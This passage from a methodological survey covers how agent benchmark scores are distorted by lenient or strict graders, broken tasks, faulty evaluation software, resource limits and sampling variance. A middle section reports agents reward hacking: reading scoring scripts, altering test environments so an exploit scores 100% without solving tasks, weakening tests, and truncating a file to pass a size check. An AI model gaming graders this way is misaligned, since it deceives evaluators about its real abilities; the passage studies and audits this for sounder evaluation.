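
$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (a_0-f_0)\,\Delta + s_1(a_1-a_0) + (1-s_1)(f_1-f_0)$$

The last term matters most on hard benchmarks, where most attempts are wrong and a lenient grader can wrongly accept more of them.

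### Valid tasks and valid outcomes

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a positive verdict shows the agent did the task. The grading equation deals with outcome validity. If task validity fails, s measures some other ability, even with a perfect grader.

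They built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in July 2025, from these conditions and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The table gives the main errors they measured, including one in CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications and which they revised as a case study.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
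|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 points too high |
| Tau-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
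| WebArena | The grader accepts surplus text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed since the makers wrote the checks | 28 points too low |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. SWE-Lancer's 100 points are what an agent could gain by exploiting the flaw, and an agent that didn't notice it would gain nothing. The KernelBench figure comes from rechecking programs that an AI system had written. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 Chrome tasks (28%) had broken, so the estimate is the largest error those tasks could cause.

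### What an agent scores for doing nothing

Some of tau-bench's airline customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses. The grader checks whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes these tasks too. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks.

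A model without tools can't change the database either, so it would pass the same impossible tasks. The GPT-4o agent would have scored about 3 points lower than that model, making the measured gain from tools negative, even though only the agent could have changed a booking.

Other researchers have found the same kind of floor. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran an empty record through tau-bench's official grader, and it passed 5 of 115 retail tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a corrected edition, tau-bench Verified, repaired dozens of invalid tasks. But *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that doing nothing earns full marks on 23 of 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The right outcome on these tasks is an unchanged database, so comparing databases can't distinguish a proper refusal from no work.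 An evaluator has to check the agent's messages or lookups as well, or leave the tasks out.

Giving the same answer to every problem can also set a baseline score. In *MathConstraint*, always answering "unsatisfiable" is correct on 101 of 329 problems (30.7%). Without tools, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B all scored below that baseline. The Python interpreter raised Llama's score by 23 points to 105 solved problems, four more than the baseline.

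Subtracting the floor from every score would be wrong, because a failing model doesn't necessarily give the constant answer. Pati and colleagues report that Sonnet without tools was right on only 16.8% of the unsolvable problems, because it usually asserted that a solution existed. So f depends on how a model answers when it can't solve a problem. If a solver runs out of time and the model then answers "unsatisfiable", it gets credit on the unsolvable problems without having proved anything, and the tool gain rises. Reporting the gain separately for solvable and unsolvable problems would reveal this, since a solvable problem requires a solution that the grader can check.

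Testing for a floor takes very little effort. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, includes an agent that takes no actions and scores zero on all 40 tasks. *StoreBench* (2026), which simulates running an online shop, tests six scripted strategies, including one that does nothing, one that carries out every available job without making any decisions, and one that tries every reward exploit its makers know of and have closed. A task qualifies only if the exploiting script scores below every honest one. The script that carries out every job earns a median of 65% of the best script's points but never reaches the pass mark, so whether activity alone counts as success depends on where the pass mark is set.

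### OpenAI's two audits of coding tests

The tests in SWE-bench come from software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one specific change. A correct solution can therefore fail because it lacks details particular to that change. In the same February 2026 article as its memory probe, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each reviewed by at least six engineers. The audit found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

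In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task is to make Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, use type hints in its diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

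These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs, and unfair tests are bound to be common among tasks that a strong model keeps failing. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10% even if every other task is sound. The audit would also have missed tasks whose tests accept almost anything, because o3 would have solved them consistently.

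OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

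OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests, descriptions that omit what the tests require, and misleading descriptions all cause correct work to fail, which lowers a. In an example The Decoder gives from the OpenLibrary project, the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass, which raises f. The agent review found low coverage in 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers named it as the most common issue for 9.4%.

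The scores show that models can pass broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Low-coverage tests can explain about 69 of these passes. In the remaining passes, at least 36, the model met requirements that were missing from the task description or contradicted it. Leading models also reached 96% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, so they must have passed at least 62 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had called nearly or completely impossible.

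Some of these passes may be good guesses based on a project's conventions, and others probably come from memorised or leaked fixes. Either way, strict tests favour models that know what the original developers chose. A model with a shell can look up how a project names similar functions, so a may be higher in the tool arm. In the invented example, if the grader accepts 90% of correct work with tools and 80% without, and f is 0.1 in both arms, the measured gain is 19 points instead of 16.

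### Correct work that graders reject

Re-examining only failed runs can show that a grader is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks of web and desktop tasks. Two AI models judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%) the agent had done the task, and in another seven (4.7%) a fault in the task or its environment had made success impossible. For instance, WebArena's grader failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. The rate varied by benchmark, from 5 of 23 runs on WebArena to none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks the records in a business database.

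The 10.7% is a share of failures, so a depends on the observed score and can't be found by subtracting 10.7% from one. If the grader accepts no wrong work, correcting the wrongly failed runs would raise an observed score of 50% to a true score of about 55%, and a would be 0.90. It would raise an observed score of 20% to almost 29%, and a would be 0.70.

Finding such errors takes expert time. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the task contributors read GPT-6 Astra's runs and explained why each had failed. Reviewers then checked those explanations against the files the agent had produced. This turned up nine wrongly failed runs out of 168. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark on reviving old software, reports 28 defects in the benchmark's grading, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong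 work. The benchmark's developers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

The ratio of 24 to 2 may arise partly because people investigate surprising failures more than expected successes. Zhang, Bai and colleagues avoided this bias by testing graders on solutions they had made correct or faulty on purpose. They took the reference solution to each tau2-bench task and either removed one step or changed one value, which should make it fail, or added a harmless lookup, which should still pass. No grader rejected a harmless version. On 89 of the 146 tasks, the grader also rejected every faulty version. On 33 tasks, it accepted at least one faulty version and rejected only 53% of them on average, so an agent that skipped one required step on those tasks would pass about half the time.

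### Wrong work that graders accept

Several groups have re-graded repairs that passed a coding benchmark's own tests. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. They first generated tests for previously untested lines of code related to the official fix. Then they had a language model write faulty versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to catch them. One Django task requires converting a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs passed without the conversion.

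The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted repairs (19.8%) from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. But tests based on the official fix can penalise harmless differences from it, although Yu and colleagues had a model look for such tests and loosen them. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), automatically generated tests that distinguish a repair from the official fix. According to *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that study confirmed an error in only 28.6% of the differing repairs it reviewed, and most of the others could not be judged either way.

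Yao and colleagues try to solve this problem by deriving their tests from the task description. An AI agent lists what the description requires, examines one accepted repair for possible violations, and writes a test for each. A test counts only if the official solution passes it. A second agent then discards tests for anything the description doesn't require. If most models miss a requirement that the description only implies, the method attributes the failure to the description rather than the repair.

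This audit refuted 1,545 of 4,487 accepted runs (34.4%) and lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The last column below estimates f as the number of refuted runs divided by the number of all wrong runs (refuted plus already failed).

| Benchmark | Accepted runs refuted | Success rate before and after | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% | 0.24 |
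| SkillsBench | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% | 0.24 |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% | 0.27 |
| SWE-Marathon | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% | 0.23 |

The implied f is about a quarter on all five benchmarks. Yao and colleagues point out that DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest rates of refuted runs, even though their makers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. The rates are higher on hard benchmarks mainly because more of the work there is wrong, so they don't show that the tests are weaker. The estimate of f treats every failed run as wrong, so the real f must be higher where strict tests have failed correct work, as on SWE-bench Verified.

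The verdicts are also less certain than they appear. A reduced version of the method, which applies the tests written for one run to all other runs of the same task, refuted 1,863 runs on three of the benchmarks. The full audit confirmed only 49% of these refutations, and Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. They also ran Yu and colleagues' method on those benchmarks, and their full audit confirmed half of its rejections. If the same were true on SWE-bench Verified, the share of wrong repairs that Yu and colleagues found would fall from 20% to about 10%, much closer to the 7.6% in the table.

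Human reviewers apply a broader standard than automated tests measure. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who had written them. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and approved 68% of them. The agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the tests indicated after adjusting for this baseline, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. About half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

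The maintainers rejected some repairs because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, and others for poor style, which many users of a private script wouldn't mind, so the result doesn't mean that half of the repairs were wrong. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. METR measured a different s, the rate at which agents produce work that a project would accept as it stands. That standard suits a company that plans to merge an agent's repairs without editing them, but a researcher who wants to know whether a shell helps a model find bugs can use a looser one. METR also had the maintainers review repairs that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a repair in only one of 27 tasks.

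### Whether tools change the error rates

None of these re-grading studies includes a matching arm without tools, so they don't show how a and f differ between arms. There is reason to expect a higher f with tools, because a model that can run a project's existing tests will fix the errors those tests reveal and leave the others. If the hidden tests resemble the visible ones, they will tend to miss the remaining errors too. Without tools, the model writes a repair in one response, which is often wrong in obvious ways and fails the hidden tests.

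Yu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much f can vary between systems under the same tests. Its value, calculated as in the table above, is 0.44 for the system that had ranked first on the leaderboard and 0.35 for the one that had ranked second. Chance could explain much of that difference, but in the invented example, a difference of 0.09 in f between the arms would add 4.5 points to the measured gain.

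### Gaming the grader

Access to an environment can also let a model satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes how this can arise during ordinary work, when an agent exploring its files finds the scoring script or notices how the grader reads its output, and uses that knowledge to raise its score. A model without tools can exploit the grader only through the text of its answer, for instance by listing every possible reply when the grader searches for the right one. Reward hacking therefore raises f mainly in the tool arm. In the invented example, the increase from 0.10 to 0.25 adds 7.5 points to the gain, and it could come from an agent that games the grader on 15% of the tasks it can't do.

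Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks yet scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The exploit worked because the graders ran their tests inside an environment that the agent could alter, and accepted the results.

How often agents exploit success criteria depends heavily on the opportunity. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicates the training data. AI judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for one type of shortcut but 16.3% on tasks where the data contained nothing to learn. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced the overall rate by only about six points. By contrast, *TensorBench* (2026) used two AI judges to check 1,393 runs on ordinary coding tasks for weakened tests, empty repairs and similar tricks, and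 five of the seven agents had rates of 1.5% or less. The other two, Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, had higher rates, and *TensorBench* describes their pass rates as looser upper bounds on real success.

The first rate measures what agents do when someone has left a shortcut, so it can't be used to correct the score on a normal benchmark. A rate of 1.5% would hardly affect a 20-point gain. An evaluator has to measure the rate on the benchmark being used, for each model and preferably for each scaffold.

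### How auditors detect it

Auditors mostly use a second AI model to read the records of the runs. They need to distinguish trying a trick from getting credit for it, because only getting credit changes the score. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing failures in computer systems, gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marks questionable behaviour, such as looking for solution files, and 0.85 marks a strategy aimed at passing the checks instead of making the repair. The strictest category also requires that the run received credit. *UserSWE* (2026) likewise calls a score untrustworthy only if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict. After each batch of runs, its researchers spend about a day reading records and adding new kinds of misconduct to their 13-item list.

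Running an agent's work can expose any type of trick, including those that a judge reading records might not recognise. Yao and colleagues' auditing agent compares the tested agent's version of the software with the official solution and with the original, unrepaired code. The unrepaired code reveals tests that pass without any work. The auditor also looks for code that no test runs, expected answers written directly into the program, and special treatment of the test inputs. In one run, the tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another file. The agent had made it smaller by cutting off the end of the data, which left a file that nobody could open.

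*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting shortcuts in an environment so that software can tell for certain whether an agent used them. This removes the judge's errors but detects only the planted shortcuts.

Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach may work better than trying to detect gaming. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published machine-learning models. In a pilot with the original code and data, they found severe gaming on five of 12 tasks. Agents reported results for a favourable part of the test data, used the test data to choose settings, altered the measure of success or wrote the outputs in by hand. In the final design, the agent never sees the test data, a separate agent runs the submitted model on it, and a third audits the run for misconduct. The auditors flagged no runs. Auditors from three model families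 also caught every known case from the pilot, so they would probably have noticed the same tricks in the final design.

The researchers had also repaired unclear definitions and missing data splits, so the improvement can't be credited to the separation alone. They note that an agent can game a task without bad intent, since an unclear measure of success can lead it to choose the version that suits it.

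### Correcting a measured gain

An evaluator can correct for grading errors by having experts re-judge a random sample of runs from each arm, both accepted and rejected. If the grader accepted a share A of the runs, P is the share of accepted runs that were wrong and N the share of rejected runs that were correct, then

$$s = A\,(1-P) + (1-A)\,N$$

Suppose again that f is 0.25 with tools and 0.1 without, and that a is 0.9 in both arms.

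| | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Correct among rejected | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tools | 57.5% | 22% | 12% | 50% |
| Without tools | 34% | 21% | 5% | 30% |

The grader accepted wrong work two and a half times as often in the tool arm. An auditor who re-judged only the accepted runs might miss this difference. The tool arm also produced more correct work, so wrong work made up almost the same share of accepted runs in both arms.

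Applying one arm's error rates to both arms can be worse than making no correction. If the evaluator measured a = 0.9 and f = 0.1 in the no-tool arm and assumed the same rates for the tool arm, the grading equation would give estimated true scores of 30 and 59. The estimated gain would be 29.4 points, which is further from the true gain of 20 than the measured gain of 23.5.

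## Faults in evaluation software, random variation and task selection

A score can be wrong even when the grading rule is sound, because the software may never apply the rule. When a model answers without tools, a server returns the text, a parser extracts the answer and the grader checks it. In the tool arm, software also has to start the environment, carry out each call, notice when the run has ended and record what happened. If one of these steps fails, the evaluation usually stores a zero, which looks the same as a failed attempt by the model. In the invented example, if faults stop a random tenth of the runs with tools, the tool arm scores 45 instead of 50 and the gain falls from 20 points to 15.

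Faults in the no-tool arm can inflate the measured gain from tools. In *MathConstraint*, the parser couldn't read 56 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 329 answers without tools. This problem didn't occur with tools, where the model could submit its answer through a function with fixed fields. If the unreadable answers had been right as often as the others, Gemini's gain from tools would have been about 11 points instead of 21.

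When a model with tools never called the submission function, Pati and colleagues' software took the answer from the model's last message. GPT-5.5 didn't call the function on 88 problems, and that answer was correct on 67 of them. Without this fallback, GPT-5.5 would have scored 60.5% with tools, six points below its no-tool score instead of 14 above it.

### Runs that the grader never scored

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found a larger fault in the Princeton researchers' Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Liu recalculated results from the leaderboard's published records without running any agent. Nine models had attempted tau-bench's airline tasks with both the leaderboard's generalist scaffold and a scaffold written for tau-bench. On the 41 tasks that involve reading or changing the database, the generalist scaffold scored 13 points lower.

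Tau-bench's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent hands the customer over to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The generalist scaffold often sent one closing message and exited before either had happened, so the grader scored only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the specialised scaffold. The leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu replayed the agents' actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to every conversation, the generalist scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43%, level with the specialised scaffold.

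Most of that rise came from tasks that only require reading the database, which an agent can pass by leaving it unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the score rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 of the newly accepted conversations contained the required change. The fault therefore hid some real successes, but fewer than the 13-point correction suggests. Comparing the scaffolds still requires the full correction, because the specialised one had already received credit under the same rule. Comparing the generalist scaffold's uncorrected scores with a fully graded no-tool arm would have understated the tool gain on these tasks by 13 points.

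### Wrong costs, wrong logs and failed re-grading

The same leaderboard overstated many costs. Its logging software records some model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the call inside it, and the leaderboard added up both. Of 134 runs with logs, 70 had exactly double the true token count and 46 had the correct one. On SciCode, all ten runs without a scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with either of the two scaffolds were recorded at about double the true cost. Kapoor and colleagues' SciCode results show tools raising costs 12- to 66-fold, but these ratios are probably about twice the true ones for most models. An evaluator who used these figures to match budgets would give the no-tool arm too much money.

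The logs also contain actions that the agent never took. To find the correct final state of the database, tau-bench's grader runs the reference solution in the agent's own environment, which adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the log showed the complete reference solution. Sorting runs by whether their logs contain tool calls would put those 58 in the wrong group.

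Re-grading old runs with newer software can introduce further errors. On four files of telecom tasks, Tau2-bench's re-grading command failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The replayed customer actions then failed, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command issued warnings but still printed a score.

Even an intended change to the grading criteria for the airline tasks reversed 77 of 800 verdicts and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. If an evaluator re-grades only the runs with tools, the measured gain from tools will include the effect of the new criteria.

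The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed its three faults within five weeks and added notes to the site. As of 3 November 2026 they had not recalculated the costs. Liu proposes several inexpensive checks:

- Report the share of runs that reached the grader. For a tool gain, this means a separate figure for each arm.
- Count each model call once, and publish the ratio of all logged usage to this total. A ratio of exactly two points to double counting.
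- Label every logged action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's.
- State which version of the grader produced each score, and list the verdicts that change in a re-grade. The software should stop if too many replayed calls return different results.
- Include a list of known errors with any records that people can download.

Liu examined only two leaderboards, so nobody knows how common such faults are. But Liu found them within days using public files, and some of the field's most careful researchers built one of the leaderboards.

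### Task order and missing tasks

The order of tasks can affect an agent's score, though evaluators usually assume it doesn't. *AI Agents That Matter* reported in 2024 that this happens on WebArena. The benchmark's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, so an agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another is more likely to fail them. This affected the evaluation of STeP, the agent with hand-written procedures for WebArena's tasks. An arm that can't post never reaches the limit, so grouping the posting tasks together makes the gain from tools look too small.

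The Princeton group also found that the developers of STeP and of LATS, one of the HumanEval agents, had marked some incorrect results as correct and left out some tasks. STeP's evaluation omitted eight of WebArena's 812 tasks. Even if STeP had failed all eight, its score would have fallen only from 35.8% to 35.4%, so the omission can't explain its lead of more than ten points.

### Memory, time limits and network speed

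An agent that builds software or trains a model needs memory, processor time and a network connection in its test environment. The no-tool arm needs almost none of these, so a shortage lowers only the tool arm's score.

Anthropic measured the effect of computing resources by running Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmark of command-line tasks, with six different allocations. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores with the most and least generous allocations differed by six percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), allocations of up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures, while larger ones helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before. Preventing spurious failures corrects the score, but resources beyond that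 are more like a larger budget, so an evaluator measuring the deployment gain should provide about as much as users will have.

Gupta and colleagues removed the memory and time limits on the same benchmark, and scores rose by about 5 to 10 points across models. Most of the increase came from a few of the 89 tasks that had repeatedly run out of time, such as compiling the game Doom for an unusual processor. Part of the time was spent waiting for slow model servers and repeating failed requests. Agents running in parallel also shared a network connection, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task required. In the invented example, losing 5 to 10 points in the tool arm would cut the gain to between 10 and 15 points.

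The time limit includes time spent waiting for the model, so a faster server can raise a score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) therefore states that its Terminal-Bench runs used a fast service tier, though its experiments didn't measure the effect. Different time limits also make scores hard to compare. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) records that the maintainers asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their results with the correct limits. OB-1 then returned to first place, so its lead didn't depend on the wrong limits.

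For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with plenty of time, memory and processor capacity, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. This version has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Such settings may need rechecking after release, because the external software that tasks depend on can change. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, lists this drift among the defects that agent benchmarks accumulate.

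Evaluators also need a rule for interrupted runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of making programs faster, excludes runs interrupted by outside failures but scores those in which the agent ran out of memory. That distinction is sensible, but excluding runs can still bias the result, because long runs are more likely to be interrupted and failed runs tend to be long. If an evaluator excluded ten interrupted runs that would all have failed from the tool arm of the invented example, the arm would score 50 out of 90, or 56%, and the gain would rise to almost 26 points. Repeating interrupted runs avoids this bias. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems for coding agents, repeats them under the same rule in every condition.

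### How uncertain a 20-point gain is

Even if all the software works, another 100 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different gain. Suppose the two arms of the invented example had attempted separate random samples of 100 tasks. The standard error of the gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{100}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}=0.068$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, either side of the 20-point gain, so it runs from 7 to 33 points.

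But the two arms usually attempt the same tasks. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by comparing the results task by task. If tools gain b tasks and lose c out of n, the margin either side of the gain is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 25 tasks gained and 5 lost, the margin of error is 10 points, and the interval for the net gain runs from 10 to 30 points. The same number of tasks solved in each condition can give a wider or narrower interval, depending on how many tasks were solved in both.

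| Tasks gained with tools | Tasks lost with tools | Gain | Margin either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 points | 7.8 points |
| 25 | 5 | 20 points | 10.0 points |
| 35 | 15 | 20 points | 13.3 points |
| 50 | 30 | 20 points | 17.1 points |

With 35 tasks gained and 15 lost, the two arms succeed on the same tasks only as often as chance would produce, so the margin of error is the same as for separate samples. Pairing narrows the interval only if the arms succeed on the same tasks more often than that. They usually do, because some tasks are easier than others.

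McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether there is any gain. If tools made no difference, each of the 30 tasks with different results would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would then occur about three times in 10,000.

An evaluator needs the result of every task for either calculation. *MathConstraint*'s totals are enough to calculate only the margin of error for separate samples, which is about seven points for both GPT-5.5's 14-point gain and gpt-oss-120b's three-point loss. The gain is therefore clear, but the loss could easily be due to chance.

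### What repeated runs add

Scores also vary when the same agent attempts the same tasks again. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the least random setting. At that level of variation, two runs of an identical agent could differ by four points, so a three-point gain from one run with tools and one without would be weak evidence that tools help.

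Publishing a lucky run makes this problem worse. When the Princeton group ran published agents five times each, many of the originally reported scores were higher than the best of the five new runs.

Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. Let V_tasks be the variance of the true gain between tasks, V_runs the variance from one run to the next, and r the number of runs per task in each arm. The margin is then

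$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}}+V_{\text{runs}}/r}{n}}$$

In the paired example with one run per task, the two variances add up to 0.26. If two runs of either arm disagree on about 13% of tasks, as in Huang's replay of GPT-5 runs, V_runs is 0.13, half of the total. Running each task five times per arm would narrow the margin from 10 points to 7.7, and more runs could not bring it below 7.1. Running 400 tasks once per arm would narrow it to 5.0 with fewer runs in total.

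Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends repeated runs over single-run accuracy, and only repeated runs can show how consistent an agent is. But for estimating an average gain, it is usually better to spend the same money on new tasks than on repeating old ones. The tasks should also be varied if the conclusion is meant to be broad. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

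At Huang's rate, two runs of the same agent on 100 tasks would show six or seven apparent gains and as many apparent losses. The five losses in the invented example are therefore no evidence that tools made any task harder. Liu cites an earlier study with Zhongyi Han in which changing a coding agent's scaffold altered the results of as many tasks as rerunning the agent with the same scaffold.

Very small benchmarks are especially unreliable. At the same rate, two runs of a 15-task benchmark would differ on about two tasks. If both went from fail to pass, a score of 0.733 would rise to 0.867, and a reader might credit the 13-point gain to a new method.

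More runs can't correct a systematic fault. If the software wrongly records half of the tool arm's runs as failures, more runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong score.

### Tasks chosen because a model failed them

Benchmark developers often keep only tasks that current models fail. A failure is partly bad luck, so a model will solve some of these tasks on another try even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean. If an evaluator selects the tasks that a model failed without tools and uses that same run as the baseline, this improvement looks like an effect of the tools.

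In the invented example, the no-tool arm fails 70 of the 100 tasks. Suppose again that the model has a 60% chance on half of all tasks and no chance on the rest. A second run without tools would solve about 12 of the 70, or 17%. With tools, the model solves 25 of the 70, or 36%. The gain from tools is therefore 36 points if the original failures are the baseline, but only about 19 points if a second no-tool run is. This error of about 17 points depends on how much chance affects which tasks the model solves. It would be 30 points if the model had a 30% chance on every task, and zero if the model always solved the same 30 tasks.

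Measuring the baseline in new runs after selecting the tasks removes this error. *MemDev-Bench* divided its tasks into subsets based on the outcomes of some runs, then measured the condition without memory in three new runs. The result still applies only to the selected kind of task, because a set chosen this way contains more tasks that are hard without tools.

Removing easy tasks also changes the gain, even without random variation. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped tasks that had become too easy to distinguish between agents. If an evaluator dropped the 25 tasks that both arms of the invented example solve, the tools would still add 20 solved tasks, but only 75 tasks would remain, so the gain would be 27 points instead of 20.

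*MathConstraint* admitted a problem only if at least one of six frontier models had failed it. Pati and colleagues don't say whether the models had tools during this screening. The filter probably didn't use the runs behind the published scores. In those runs, all six models solved the benchmark's one Hamiltonian-cycle problem both with and without tools, so the filter would have rejected it. If the screening runs were separate for every problem, regression to the mean doesn't inflate the published gains.

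The filter may still have skewed the benchmark towards problems that are hard without tools, if the models had no tools during screening. The screening models' average gain of 28 points would then be higher than on unfiltered problems. The six models not used in screening gained only 11 points on average, but this is weak evidence of such an effect. The screening models also gained more on the easier companion set, by 8 points compared with 1, so they may be better at using a solver. The filter was also lenient, since a single failure was enough to admit a problem and Claude 4.6 Sonnet failed more than 80% of the final set without tools. If the screening was without tools, the filter can have removed few of the harder candidates, so its effect on the gain is probably small.

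## What evaluations disclose and how to design a sounder comparison

A reader can check a published tool gain for these confounds only if the evaluators say how they ran both arms, and often they don't. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository and still couldn't tell which score to cite. The two reports had used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

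### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight on agent benchmarks and four on static tests such as HumanEval. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five fields.

| Field | What full disclosure requires | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, tasks used, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
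| Scaffold | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by category and task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models or gave a digest of its test environment. A digest is a code computed from the environment's files, and it changes if the files do. Some papers gave a tag instead, but a tag is a name that its owner can later attach to different files.

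A single auditor did the scoring in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. For two of the agent papers, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor worked from the abstract and the repository's front page, so the finding about cost is based on a full reading of only six. The scoring also looks uneven. MBPP, a static programming test, got full marks for cost because its paper reported training computation, but SWE-bench's paper also reported it and got zero. Giving MBPP a zero too would lower the static mean to 0.59.

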